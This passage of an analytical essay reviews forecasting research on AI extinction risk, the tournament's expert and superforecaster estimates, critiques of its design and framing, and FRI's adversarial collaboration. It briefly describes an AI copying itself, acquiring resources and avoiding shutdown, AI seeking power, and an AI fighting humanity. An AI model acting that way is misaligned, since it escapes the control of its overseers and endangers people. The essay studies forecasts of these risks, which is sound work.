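Karger answered some of these criticisms in the 2024 interview that Rodriguez and Harris published. He had followed the online discussions as an administrator and agreed that their quality varied. Some were excellent, while others resembled "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". He couldn't say what share was good or bad, but he had seen serious engagement from all the groups.

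He also objected that critics can always say participants should have thought for longer. He thought the XPT had drawn more engagement from experts and superforecasters than any other study of these topics. That is a good reason to prefer it to a quick survey, but it doesn't show that the participants thought hard enough about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether too little thought was the explanation in a smaller study devoted to AI. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that neither side moved substantially towards the other.

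Karger largely agreed with the critics about the tournament's design. He said he would now ask fewer questions and give the debates more structure, perhaps by putting people who disagreed on a video call. He called the recruitment of experts "somewhat ad hoc". About 500 people had applied, and research assistants had judged who counted as an expert and in which field. He would have preferred to invite a sample from a defined population, such as people who had published computer science papers, so that readers would know whom the experts represented.

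The uneven dropout, 19% of superforecasters and 51% of experts, raises the same question. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement said that entering a long forecasting tournament is normal for a superforecaster but odd for an expert. The experts who signed up and stayed may therefore have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone. If so, the 3% forecast is higher than AI experts in general would have given.

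That may well be true of who signed up. There is less evidence that dropout had the same effect, because the AI experts' median forecast fell during the tournament, and it would have tended to rise if mainly the least worried experts had left.

Karger trusted the final medians on the grounds that the people who stayed had barely changed their minds, but that is hard to reconcile with a median that fell by half. Either some of the AI experts who stayed lowered their forecasts, or the ones who left had been more worried than the rest. It is also unclear how many of the people who left are still counted in the final medians, because 71 of the tournament's 80 experts have an answer on AI extinction, far more than would remain if half had gone. Given these doubts, it would be reasonable to treat the AI experts' view as between 3% and 6%.

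### Does expertise matter more for AI?

Other readers discounted the superforecasters for a reason that didn't depend on flaws in the tournament. One commenter argued that subject knowledge matters more for forecasting AI than for forecasting geopolitics, where superforecasters had built most of their track record.

Most people have read about wars, elections and diplomacy all their lives and have a passable idea of how they work, but in 2022 few laypeople understood AI even that well. Geopolitics also changes slowly enough that its basic elements will still be familiar in a few years, whereas forecasts about AI concern systems that nobody has built yet.

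The commenter also discussed base rates, the frequencies of similar events in the past. A forecaster can estimate how likely a prime minister is to lose office within a year by counting how often prime ministers have done so and adjusting for the circumstances. There is no comparable record for machines that surpass human intelligence, so much depends on what the forecaster compares them with. The sceptics McCluskey met compared AI with overhyped technologies, which suggests a small effect, while comparing it with the arrival of a more capable species suggests a much larger one. A record of accurate political forecasts is weak evidence that a person will choose well between such comparisons.

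*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of research on the two groups, supports part of this argument, suggesting that in complex fields such as machine learning there "could be significant returns to knowledge and expertise". But that is a reason to consult competent machine-learning practitioners, and McCluskey had noticed none among the experts he met. Technical knowledge is also likely to help more in forecasting how fast AI will improve than in judging whether it could kill everyone. Even on nearer-term questions, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall.

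Another commenter concluded that the right people to consult worked at the leading AI companies. Outsiders could extrapolate spending, the price of computing power and scaling laws, which describe how AI systems improve with more computing power and data. Anything more detailed was often a trade secret or too dangerous to publish. The commenter therefore expected that inferring these employees' beliefs from their words and actions would give better estimates than another tournament.

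AI company staff know things that outsiders don't, which should help them forecast the next few years of progress. Their beliefs about extinction are much harder to infer. A person might join an AI company because they think the danger is small, because they think it is large and want to reduce it, or because the work is interesting and well paid. The commenter had in mind companies that were already trying to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Those companies probably attract people who take that risk seriously, so their staff's concern would partly reflect who applied for the jobs.

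### An early test: the cost of training

By mid-2023 one of the tournament's questions, on the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024, seemed to offer an early test of the forecasts. The median superforecaster predicted $35 million and the median expert $65 million. In an online discussion of the results, a commenter cited the blogger Scott Alexander as saying that the superforecasters had probably already got this badly wrong, because GPT-4 seemed to have cost about $60 million, though that estimate was very uncertain. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, less than five months after forecasts closed.

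The commenter added that low forecasts of progress tend to be proved wrong sooner than high ones. The cost of the most expensive run so far can only go up, so one expensive run can disprove a low forecast at any time, but a high forecast cannot be disproved until the deadline has passed. In 2023, therefore, the superforecasters' forecasts could already be proved too low, but no one's could yet be proved too high.

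If the $60 million estimate was right, though, the superforecasters' median was already too low by a factor of at least 1.7, and any costlier run before the deadline would increase the error. The commenter's caution applies to the comparison with the experts, whose median looked almost exactly right in 2023 but would also turn out too low if costs kept rising. McCluskey's own median for 2024 was $300 million.

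McCluskey reports that participants sceptical about AI risk expected the largest run to cost $100 million by 2030, while those concerned about it expected $156 million. His own forecast was $12 billion. If costs rose anywhere near as fast as he expected, both groups' forecasts would be far too low, and the result would give almost no evidence about which group was right about the danger. He didn't expect it to change anyone's mind about catastrophe by much.

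The domain experts' forecast on this question, apparently for 2030, was once much closer to McCluskey's, but it fell from $10 billion to $180 million during the tournament. He thought the drop probably meant something important but couldn't say what. It might show that the sceptics had talked the experts out of a better forecast. But if as few AI experts answered this question as answered the one about computing power, one or two people could have caused the drop.

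## 2023: readers who sided with the superforecasters

Some readers defended the superforecasters' 0.38% in the same online discussions where McCluskey and others explained why they gave it little weight. These readers argued that superforecasters had beaten specialists before, and that the experts' 3% was partly due to who the experts were and how FRI had asked the question.

### A record of beating specialists

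In the 2010s, a US intelligence agency funded tournaments in which Tetlock's volunteers forecast world events. By most accounts, the best volunteers did better than professional intelligence analysts. One commenter cited this result against the claim that AI experts must be right because they know more about AI, arguing that CIA analysts had also known more about geopolitics than the amateurs but had still made worse forecasts.

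The commenter thought superforecasters do well because they are good at combining other people's opinions, including those of experts. The superforecasters had access to the same survey of AI researchers as everyone else in the tournament, and they had spent months hearing the experts' arguments. The commenter asked why they had remained unpersuaded if those arguments were strong.

According to Karger, in the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, some experts justified their forecasts by citing Toby Ord's book. Superforecasters replied that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence, and these exchanges made no progress. The superforecasters had a point, but they were rejecting an appeal to authority and may never have addressed Ord's reasons.

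The experts had also spent months hearing the superforecasters' arguments, and their median was still eight times the superforecasters' at the end. Having heard the other side is therefore a reason to trust the superforecasters over the experts only if superforecasters are better at weighing arguments, and the evidence for that is their track record.

The superforecasters' record against intelligence analysts is less clear than the commenter suggested. According to *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, the amateurs' advantage came partly from a better method of combining forecasts. Karger was also cautious in the interview, saying that ordinary people's forecasts were as accurate as those of experts, or maybe more accurate, in some fields. That is still impressive for people without access to secret information, but it doesn't show that superforecasters usually beat specialists.

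The superforecasters' track record also comes from short-range questions, and a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that Tetlock himself had doubted whether longer-range forecasts would be useful. The record contains little evidence about very unlikely events. Someone's 75% forecasts are easy to check by counting whether about three in four come true, but checking forecasts below 1% requires many more cases.

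Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated events a 0.38% chance. If that is correct, there is a 68% chance that none of them happens. If the true chance of each is 3%, that falls to 5%. It would therefore take about a hundred such questions to distinguish a forecaster who is right to say 0.38% from one who should have said 3%. Karger said there was very little research of this kind on anyone.

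Another commenter noted that some forecasters with excellent records were more worried about AI. The blogger Scott Alexander, reviewing a forecasting contest he had run in 2023, singled out the forecasting team Samotsvety, the Metaculus website and possibly the forecaster Peter Wildeford. The commenter said that all three gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster, but admitted that this was a tiny sample and that these forecasters might have absorbed their views from their communities. Still, Metaculus's estimate in Hadshar's table was 1.9%, five times the superforecasters' median of 0.38%, so a reader who wants to follow the best track record would not necessarily choose the lower figure.

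Defenders of the superforecasters could also cite a later finding by Karger and colleagues that the participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future, but not for the near future, when they might soon be proved wrong. This could mean that they exaggerated where nobody could check. But people who sincerely expect AI to become dangerous only once it is far more capable would make the same forecasts. As Karger said in the interview, an exponential curve and a flat line are hard to tell apart near the start.

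### Who the experts were

About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters told FRI that they had attended an effective altruism meetup. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members consider AI one of the greatest threats to humanity. One commenter thought that recruiting so many people from the movement had probably raised the experts' estimates.

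This might explain almost all of the gap between the groups in the most extreme case, where 42% of the 29 AI experts, or 12 people, had been to a meetup and were also the 12 most worried. Without them, the median would be the ninth-lowest of the original 29 forecasts. A quarter of the experts gave 0.25% or less, so the ninth-lowest was probably not far above that.

The real effect must be smaller, because some who had been to a meetup were surely less worried than some who hadn't. The 42% also covers experts in all fields, and the share among AI experts could be higher or lower. Attendance isn't necessarily a source of bias, either. Someone who has studied AI and concluded that it is dangerous has a good reason to seek out people working on the problem, and dropping that person's forecast would mean discarding a judgement because of its conclusion.

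The experts' answers on nuclear war also suggest that they were not just repeating effective altruist views. Another commenter expected effective altruists to give a low probability of extinction from nuclear war, since Ord's estimate for existential catastrophe was only 0.1%. The XPT's nuclear experts put the probability of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at 0.55%. This is only weak evidence, because few of the nuclear experts may have been effective altruists.

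The suggestion that experts who join such a tournament are unusually open to strange ideas is harder to check, but its author proposed two tests. FRI could give participants a standard personality questionnaire and see whether the more open ones, or the more anxious ones, were more worried about AI. It could also recruit academics who work on unrelated subjects and are willing to spend as much time as the experts did. If they also gave high estimates, the type of person who volunteers to debate extinction risks might explain the result.

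Karger accepted part of the criticism. He called the experts a convenience sample, meaning people who were available and willing, and said FRI did not claim they represented experts in general. But he thought selection could also have lowered the experts' estimates, since the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend 50 hours forecasting them. He was not too worried about missing such people, because the experts' figures were close to those in earlier surveys.

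Selection also affected the superforecasters. While recruiting them, Karger heard from three who declined, preferring to do crossword puzzles or read, because they thought the risks were negligible and the experts wrong. If many others stayed away for the same reason, the typical superforecaster put the risk even lower than the 0.38% median. Those three alone would hardly matter, since adding three forecasts of zero to the 88 would move the median by less than two places in the ranking.

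Agreement with earlier surveys could also be evidence that selection hadn't raised the experts' estimates, but only if those surveys didn't have the same problem. The commenter who brought up the 42% figure thought they had it, because only 17% of the researchers invited to a large 2022 survey had replied, and those worried about AI might be more likely to reply. Katja Grace, who led that survey and others like it, answers this objection in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in 2025.

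For the 2023 survey, Grace's team invited about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part. The invitation described the subject as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey, so few can have quit because the questions about extinction annoyed them. The median answer was 5% on most versions of those questions and 10% on one. The median was also 5% among people who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

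That is good evidence that the result didn't come from a small group of activists. It gives less support to the XPT's 3%, because the survey's questions also covered outcomes "similarly" bad to extinction, such as humanity permanently losing power over its future. Grace acknowledges that many respondents may have had those in mind. AI researchers seem much more worried than the superforecasters that something terrible will happen, but the survey doesn't show how many of them expect everyone to die.

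### Percentages and odds

FRI also surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public. Their median forecasts were 5% for extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction from AI, both between the superforecasters' and the experts' figures.

FRI then asked members of the same sample again, this time to complete the phrase "1 in X". It also showed them ten events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause, and to 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI, which was 600,000 times lower than before.

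One commenter suspected that the experts' 3% might be the result of anchoring, in which a number people have just seen influences the number they give. Most percentages people see in daily life are between 1% and 99%, while they usually see odds used for lotteries and other unlikely events. Someone who thinks AI extinction is extremely unlikely but possible may have no number in mind and pick one that sounds small. As a percentage, that might be 2%. The equivalent odds, 1 in 50, sound enormous compared with the odds of dying from lightning, so the same person asked for odds writes 1 in a million.

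Another commenter thought the list of rare events had affected people's answers more than the switch to odds had. FRI had changed both at once, so its result couldn't separate their effects. The commenter proposed showing one group the same rare events with percentages, and another group odds with only common events, such as rolling a five on a die.

In one further test, which Karger described in the interview, FRI removed the least likely events from the list, and several respondents again chose the lowest number listed. Their answers evidently depended on the examples, so 1 in 15 million is no more a considered estimate than 5%. Karger wasn't sure whether these people were badly wrong about the risk or just meant that it was very low.

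An FRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, replied that framing probably affected the tournament's participants less than the public, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The commenter agreed but pointed out that a much smaller effect could still be huge. For example, if the odds format had lowered the superforecasters' median a thousandfold and the experts' ten-thousandfold, the superforecasters' 0.38% would have become about 1 in 260,000 and the experts' 3% about 1 in 330,000, nearly closing the gap between them. If the format had lowered both by the same factor, the experts' median would still have been about eight times as high.

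So the public's answers don't show whether the format caused the experts' higher figure. To find out, FRI would have to repeat the experiment with experts and superforecasters, which it had not done by the time of Karger's 2024 interview.

The tournament's other forecasts make an effect of that size unlikely, though. The AI experts' median for extinction was 3% by 2100 but only 0.02% by 2030, so at least half of them were evidently willing to write small fractions of a percent when they thought a risk was that low.

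Grace makes a related argument about the larger surveys. Someone who believes the chance is 0.0001%, but feels obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, which is hard to explain as an imprecise way of writing one in a million. People who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher estimates, when they should have given lower ones if reflection and a few examples of rare events were enough to bring estimates down.

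The commenter replied that this assumes people have a precise belief that they then round. If they only have a feeling that the risk is remote, they could easily turn it into 5% and might then stick to that number. This may well describe some of the researchers who answered a short questionnaire. It is less plausible for people who spent months defending their numbers against sceptics, although doing so could also have made them more attached to those numbers.

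Another worry about anchoring concerns the background material on AI, which listed seven earlier estimates of the risk. Four were exactly 5%, and the others were 10%, 0.05% and a range from 0 to 10%. A commenter doubted it was a coincidence that the experts had ended up near 5%, and thought the superforecasters had been better at resisting the influence of those estimates.

The experts do not seem to have anchored much on 5%. Half of their forecasts were at most 0.25% or at least 12%, and their median fell from 6% to 3% during the tournament, ending further from 5%. The experts also came from much the same population as the people who had made the earlier estimates, so the two groups' forecasts would probably have been somewhat similar anyway. A participant who had put AI extinction at 22% suspected that the list had held estimates down because others treated Ord's 10% as the extreme position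 and didn't want to seem even crazier.

In 2025 the odds experiment came up in a dispute about another FRI project, a regular survey of AI experts. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objects that one question offered three scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and even the slowest was fast. It cites the experiment as proof that wording can change answers enormously. One of the survey's authors replied that the experiment showed how hard it is to measure very small probabilities, a different problem from question wording in general. That seems right, and it means the experiment bears much more on the XPT's extinction figures than on, say, the experts' 25% chance of explosive economic growth.

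### Extinction by AI as a geopolitical question

The commenter who raised the 42% figure also argued that AI experts are experts in the wrong subject. If an AI tried to wipe out humanity, people would fight back, and who would win depends on weapons, governments and armies, which people who build software don't usually study. The commenter would take an AI researcher's predictions about AI seriously, but not a prediction that an AI will invent all-powerful nanomachines and take over the planet within a month. On this view, superforecasters should be better at forecasting such a conflict, because their record is largely in geopolitics.

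Some of the tournament's results support this. Karger said in the interview that both groups expected AI to progress quickly. The experts' median date for an AI system meeting a long list of capabilities was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. For an AI having written three *New York Times* bestsellers, the dates were 2038 and 2050. All four dates are decades before 2100. Karger thought the groups differed more over whether governments would intervene and how dangerous the technology would be. Knowing how to train an AI doesn't obviously help anyone predict what governments will do.

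But the two groups' forecasts of economic growth differed widely, so they can't have agreed on what such an AI would do to the world. Technical knowledge might help in predicting those effects. It should also help in judging whether developers can make an AI that shares human aims. If they can, there may be no struggle between humans and AI to forecast.

If the commenter were right, the gap should also shrink when the experts do know about war. The XPT's nuclear experts study weapons, deterrence and conflict between states, yet they put the chance of extinction from nuclear war at 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. The ratio for AI was almost the same. The gap in percentage points was much smaller for nuclear war, but only because both groups thought it less likely to kill everyone. Ignorance of geopolitics therefore can't be the main reason experts gave higher figures.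 Either specialists tend to overrate the danger they study, or superforecasters tend to underrate dangers that have never happened.

Superforecasters' experience of geopolitics may not transfer very well either. They have forecast elections, treaties and wars between states whose strengths were roughly known. In a conflict with a machine more capable than any human, the opponent's abilities would be the main unknown.

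### The 0.38% figure as a reason for calm

Most people who defended the superforecasters did so in comment threads. Columnists, economists and policy writers seem rarely to have used the 0.38% forecast to tell readers not to worry, and even writers who preferred the superforecasters did not do so.

The blog post *How Likely Is A Catastrophe Or Extinction Level Event?* sides with the superforecasters on the size of the danger because of their track record. It does not dismiss the danger, however, and concludes that both groups consider AI turning on humans a genuine concern and rank it high among the threats.

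Economists have used the figure as the low end of a range. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), named after a slang term for the probability that AI will destroy humanity, examines how much extinction risk a planner acting for everyone's benefit should accept in return for faster economic growth. Its "Nothing Ever Changes" scenario, labelled "Superforecasters", has a 0.38% risk. The paper presents its numbers as rough illustrations and doesn't argue that this one is correct.

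The scenario's name is misleading, though. The median superforecaster expected advanced AI by 2060 and thought AI was the most likely of the tournament's named risks to cause extinction. A reader who sees the 0.38% figure only in this paper could easily assume it came from people who expected AI to fizzle out.

Clancy relies more heavily on the tournament, calling its forecasts "the gold standard" for estimating the risk of biological catastrophe, while adding that they are not necessarily correct. But the study gives no reason to worry less about AI.

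Committed sceptics probably had little use for the 0.38% figure because it was far above their own estimates. When the philosopher David Thorstad was asked in 2021 for the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070, he gave 0.00002%, which is thousands of times smaller. How alarming the figure seems also depends on how a writer presents it. As a percentage it looks close to zero, but it is also 1 in 263, more than a thousand times the figure FRI gave the public for the chance of dying from lightning.

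Later forecasts make it even harder to cite superforecasters as a reason to relax about AI in general. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Such an event could fall far short of extinction, so the 70% is compatible with a low extinction forecast. Superforecasters and experts both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. In 2022, participants with low extinction forecasts had often said they expected governments to step in.

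## 2024: the organisers decline to choose a side

Critics of the XPT complained that its participants knew too little about AI, or spent too little time on it, for their disagreement to mean much. When these complaints appeared in July 2023, FRI had already run a smaller study that could test them. In April and May of that year, it had 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI spend eight weeks debating only that subject.

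FRI published the results in March 2024. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, calls the method an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what would change their minds. The study gave FRI a new explanation of why the two sides disagreed, but FRI still did not tell readers which side to believe.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

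The eleven sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) had all given AI extinction a very low probability in the XPT. FRI wanted better advocates for the other side than the XPT's experts. It asked staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, and other people in the effective altruism movement to recommend experts who were worried about AI and could argue the case thoughtfully.

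Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined this as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or world output below $1 trillion a year. This definition is somewhat broader than the XPT's question about extinction.

| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the study | 80 | 31 |
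| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than humans at over 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| At least one very bad outcome from AI in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

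The gap on catastrophe is much wider than the XPT's because FRI picked people who disagreed, so the 25% is not an estimate of what AI experts in general believe. The concerned group's median fell by five points during the study, but this was not all due to the sceptics. Of the six members who lowered their forecasts, three attributed the change to the attention that policymakers and the public had started giving AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

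### Would more effort or more evidence help?

FRI tested four explanations for the disagreement:

1. Participants had not engaged properly or had misunderstood each other.
2. They expected different things to happen in the next few years.
3. They expected different things in the long run.
4. They had different views of how the world works, which went well beyond AI.

Scott Alexander had offered a version of the lack-of-engagement explanation for the XPT. He suggested that many participants had never encountered the arguments about AI extinction, and that a couple of months' discussion alongside a dozen other questions was not enough to absorb them. In the new study, participants had time to absorb the arguments and could summarise the other side's case well, but they still hardly changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate evidence" against the explanation. Karger went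 further in the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published in September 2024, where he said he thought FRI could reject it. He saw no sign that people who disagreed after 50 or 100 hours would have agreed after 1,000.

The more cautious verdict is better, because FRI had recruited 22 people with strong, opposing opinions, who were probably among the hardest to persuade. Their failure to agree shows that people can understand each other's arguments about AI and still disagree widely, but not that the typical XPT superforecaster, who may have thought much less about AI, would have stayed at 0.38% after 80 hours on the subject.

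To test whether the two sides disagreed about the near future, FRI asked participants for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. Most would be answered by 2030. For each one, participants estimated how likely a "yes" was and how high they would then consider the risk of catastrophe.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. FRI compared pairs of participants from opposite sides and calculated that, for the median pair, learning the answer would shrink the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average.

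That average hides how the sceptics would react to a "yes". By Karger's account, they gave such a finding about a 1% chance, and if it happened they would raise their forecast of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. Their present forecast has to equal the average of the two possible later ones, weighted by how likely each is. So if METR found nothing, they would go down to only about 0.09%:

0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 0.09% ≈ 0.1%

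The sceptics were therefore 99% sure that the answer would barely change their estimate. Near-term evidence looked weak partly because they did not expect any of it to be alarming. If they were wrong about that, their estimate would rise tenfold but remain far below the concerned group's 20%.

Karger gave two other reasons for caution. FRI asked about one crux at a time because 30 yes-or-no questions have more than a billion possible combinations of answers, but several surprises together might change more minds than any one of them. People may also be bad at predicting their own reactions, and he knew of no good data on whether they can.

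Even so, the finding fits the XPT's own results, in which the most and least worried participants made similar forecasts for the next few years. Commonly debated questions, such as AI's near-term effect on the economy, were also weak cruxes. The sceptics were mostly waiting for real demonstrations, such as an AI seeking power in harmful ways or new lethal technologies. The concerned group cared more about progress in alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. They would also have changed their forecasts considerably if major powers had gone to war, perhaps because governments would then rush to build more powerful AI.

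Another highly informative crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because a change of mind by trusted peers suggests that they have learned something new. That is a sensible reason, but it means that the forecasters to whom outsiders might defer were partly prepared to defer to one another, so eleven of them don't provide eleven independent judgements.

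### A disagreement about timing

The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would be better than humans at nearly all economically valuable mental work, slightly higher than the concerned group's estimate. Some thought this would not be enough to endanger humanity, either because AI would also need great physical abilities or because many tasks would still require people.

The two sides were also surprisingly close in their forecasts for the next thousand years. FRI asked about several bad outcomes: AI causing extinction, misaligned AI halving the population, and AI reducing average human well-being to below 4 out of 10. The sceptics put the chance of at least one of these happening at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is largely about when AI becomes dangerous. The concerned group put most of its probability before 2100,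 while the sceptics spread theirs more evenly over the thousand years.

This conclusion needs some care because FRI both extended the period from about 77 years to 1,000 and added outcomes that fall far short of extinction. If the sceptics had spread their 30% evenly over the 1,000 years, about 2.3 points would fall before 2100, some 19 times their 0.12% forecast for existential catastrophe. So either they thought later centuries much more dangerous than this one, or a good part of the 30% was for outcomes that most of humanity would survive. Readers can't tell from the published medians how much each contributed.

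The dates for AI displacing humans, 2045 and 2450, are hard to interpret too. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study asked whether the question covered people who choose to follow the advice of AI systems that really serve their interests, or who gradually turn themselves into something like AI. Two people with the same expectations about technology could give very different dates depending on whether they counted such cases. The commenter also thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general, and found the focus on extinction misleading.

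80,000 Hours, the careers-advice organisation that interviewed Karger, made the thousand-year result the main message of its newsletter *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024): even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe. In the interview, Rodriguez took this result to mean that both camps might want many of the same precautions, though one would want them more urgently.

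That depends on whether precautions taken now would still help centuries later. Someone who expects AI to overtake humanity around 2450 could reasonably leave most of the work to people who will know what the machines are like. Some sceptics reasoned differently. One said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought the policies should be the same whether the chance of most people dying was 1% or 25%. But the median sceptic put the chance of existential catastrophe at 0.12%, about an eighth of the 1% they were discussing.

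### A disagreement about how the world works

The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and so thought the sudden end of humanity very unlikely. The concerned group reasoned from the arrival of humans, a more intelligent species that drove large mammals to extinction on most continents, and thought our own prospects would be poor once AI was much more capable than we are. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics thought were of little use for prediction.

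FRI based this part of its explanation on reading the debates, and Karger said it was much harder to establish with data. He hoped to ask people whether the world came close to nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War. If those who said yes were also the most worried about AI, the disagreement might really be about how fragile the world is.

In 2023 FRI had left open the possibility that the gap between its two groups came from thin debate or ignorance of the subject, in which case better-informed people might agree. By March 2024 it saw the gap as a disagreement about worldview and timing that study and a few more years of AI progress were unlikely to settle. This makes it harder to justify deferring to either group, because people usually defer to those who know more or have thought harder, and FRI found little sign that either explained the gap. A reader who sides with one group is also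 accepting its starting point.

### The study in Vox

Dylan Matthews presented the study to a general audience on 13 March 2024, in the Vox article *Why can't anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* Matthews begins by admitting to still not knowing whom to believe after writing a lot about the subject, because people with a deep understanding of AI are on both sides. The article describes the outcomes participants were forecasting as "extinction or, at best, hell on earth".

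Matthews was most interested in the burden of proof. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but each thought the other side was making the extraordinary claim. For the sceptics, that claim was that a species hundreds of thousands of years old was about to die out, while for the concerned group it was that humans could live safely alongside something smarter than themselves. Matthews thought most people outside the field would side with the sceptics on this, but could see the concerned group's point. The article ends without a recommendation. Matthews felt no surer how much to worry, but better able to see why the question is hard.

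This is a fair account of FRI's conclusions, and it leans less towards the superforecasters than The Economist's article did. But it describes the participants simply as experts and superforecasters, as if the XPT's two groups had met again. A reader could easily conclude that AI experts typically put the risk of catastrophe at 20% or more, when the XPT's AI experts gave a median of 3% for extinction. The headline is similarly misleading, since FRI chose these 22 people because they disagreed.

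### Karger on whom to trust

In the interview, Rodriguez asked Karger which group to defer to and described her own experience. Before seeing the results, she would have expected to trust the superforecasters. But when she saw that their figures were lower than the experts' and, for some risks, lower than her own, she wanted to give the experts more weight. This made her suspicious of herself, rightly, because people who choose an authority after seeing its answer may be choosing it only because they like the answer.

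Karger replied that he held fairly strong beliefs about these risks and that the tournament had not changed them much. He cited the superforecasters' proven accuracy and the experts' closeness to a fast-changing field as the case for each group, then argued that both could be wrong. Both groups' figures could be much too high if people cannot tell a chance of one in a million from one in a trillion, or either from 1%, and hardly anyone has tested whether they can.

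He did have some evidence against the simplest version of this worry, that experts exaggerate every small risk. Experts and superforecasters both put the probability of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroid impacts, at about 0.004%. So experts could give very low probabilities when they had a record of past events to work from. This is weaker evidence about their AI forecasts, because AI has no such record.

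The truth may also lie outside the range of the two groups' forecasts, because both could be too low. Karger gave an example from the tournament's question about the cost of the largest AI training run. By September 2024, he expected both groups' medians to turn out too low.

For this reason he resisted settling on a figure in the middle. A compromise would also require another judgement, about how to average 0.38% and 3%, which the tournament's results can't settle. The ordinary average is 1.69%, while the geometric mean, which is halfway between them in terms of ratios, is about 1.07%.

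Karger saw the figures as a baseline for debate. Economists have regularly surveyed forecasters about inflation and growth since the 1960s, and he wanted something similar for existential risk, so that people could say whether they were more or less worried than the forecasters, and why. He also understood why officials might hesitate to act on a "black box number" from a group recruited online when their own analysts could explain the mechanisms behind a decision.

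### Testing a decision with both figures

Karger advised making the calculation twice, once with each group's forecast. If both forecasts lead to the same decision, it doesn't matter which group one trusts, but if they lead to different decisions, one should be less confident in the choice.

Suppose a government would spend $1 million for each life it expects to save, and is considering a safety programme that would remove one-thousandth of the risk of AI extinction by 2100. With eight billion people in the world, the programme would save about 30,000 lives on average if the risk is 0.38%, and 240,000 if it is 3%. The programme is therefore worth up to about $30 billion using the superforecasters' figure and $240 billion using the experts'.

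| Cost of the programme | Worth buying at 0.38%? | Worth buying at 3%? |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | Yes | Yes |
| $100 billion | No | Yes |
| $300 billion | No | No |

The government can buy the $10 billion programme and reject the $300 billion one without deciding whom to trust. The $100 billion programme fails Karger's test, and his advice doesn't cover how to decide on it. One way is to find the level of risk at which the programme becomes worth its cost, which is 1.25%. A weighted average of the two forecasts reaches that level if the experts' figure gets about a third of the weight. The government then needs to decide only whether the experts deserve at least that much weight, which is easier than choosing an exact probability. However, this requires the kind of weighting that Karger was reluctant to recommend.

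Karger's test is also limited because, as he warns, the truth may lie outside the two figures. With the adversarial collaboration's final medians, 0.12% and 20%, the same programme would be worth about $9.6 billion to a sceptic and $1.6 trillion to a concerned participant, if a collapse counts as being as bad as extinction. The sceptic would now narrowly reject the $10 billion programme, the concerned participant would fund the $300 billion one, and the two would disagree on all three decisions. A decision that passes the test with 0.38% and 3% doesn't depend on the dispute between the XPT's two groups, but it may still be wrong.

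The choice of group mattered in Matt Clancy's study of the returns to science, which Rodriguez raised in the interview. Clancy weighed the benefits of scientific progress against the danger that new biological technology would cause a catastrophe, and took the size of that danger from the XPT. Rodriguez said that using the experts' forecasts instead of the superforecasters' made "really big differences" to the results. The gains from faster science easily outweigh a small enough danger, but a large enough one could cancel even very large gains.

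Karger admired the study because it let readers see how far the results depended on the forecasts. Clancy went further than Karger would and leaned towards the superforecasters. Someone advising on research funding would understandably want to choose a side, since a funder has to decide whether to pay for more science even when the calculation gives two answers. Karger's position suits a tournament organiser, who only has to report the disagreement, better than it suits the people who use the tournament's results.

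### Outside reviewers and the journal version

In the summer of 2024 The Unjournal, which publishes open reviews of research, released two evaluations of FRI's 2023 working paper. After the journal version came out in 2025, The Unjournal asked the AI model Claude to work out which of the reviewers' suggestions FRI had adopted. Nobody has verified the resulting *Deep Analysis*, and The Unjournal warned that Claude or the reviewers might have made mistakes.

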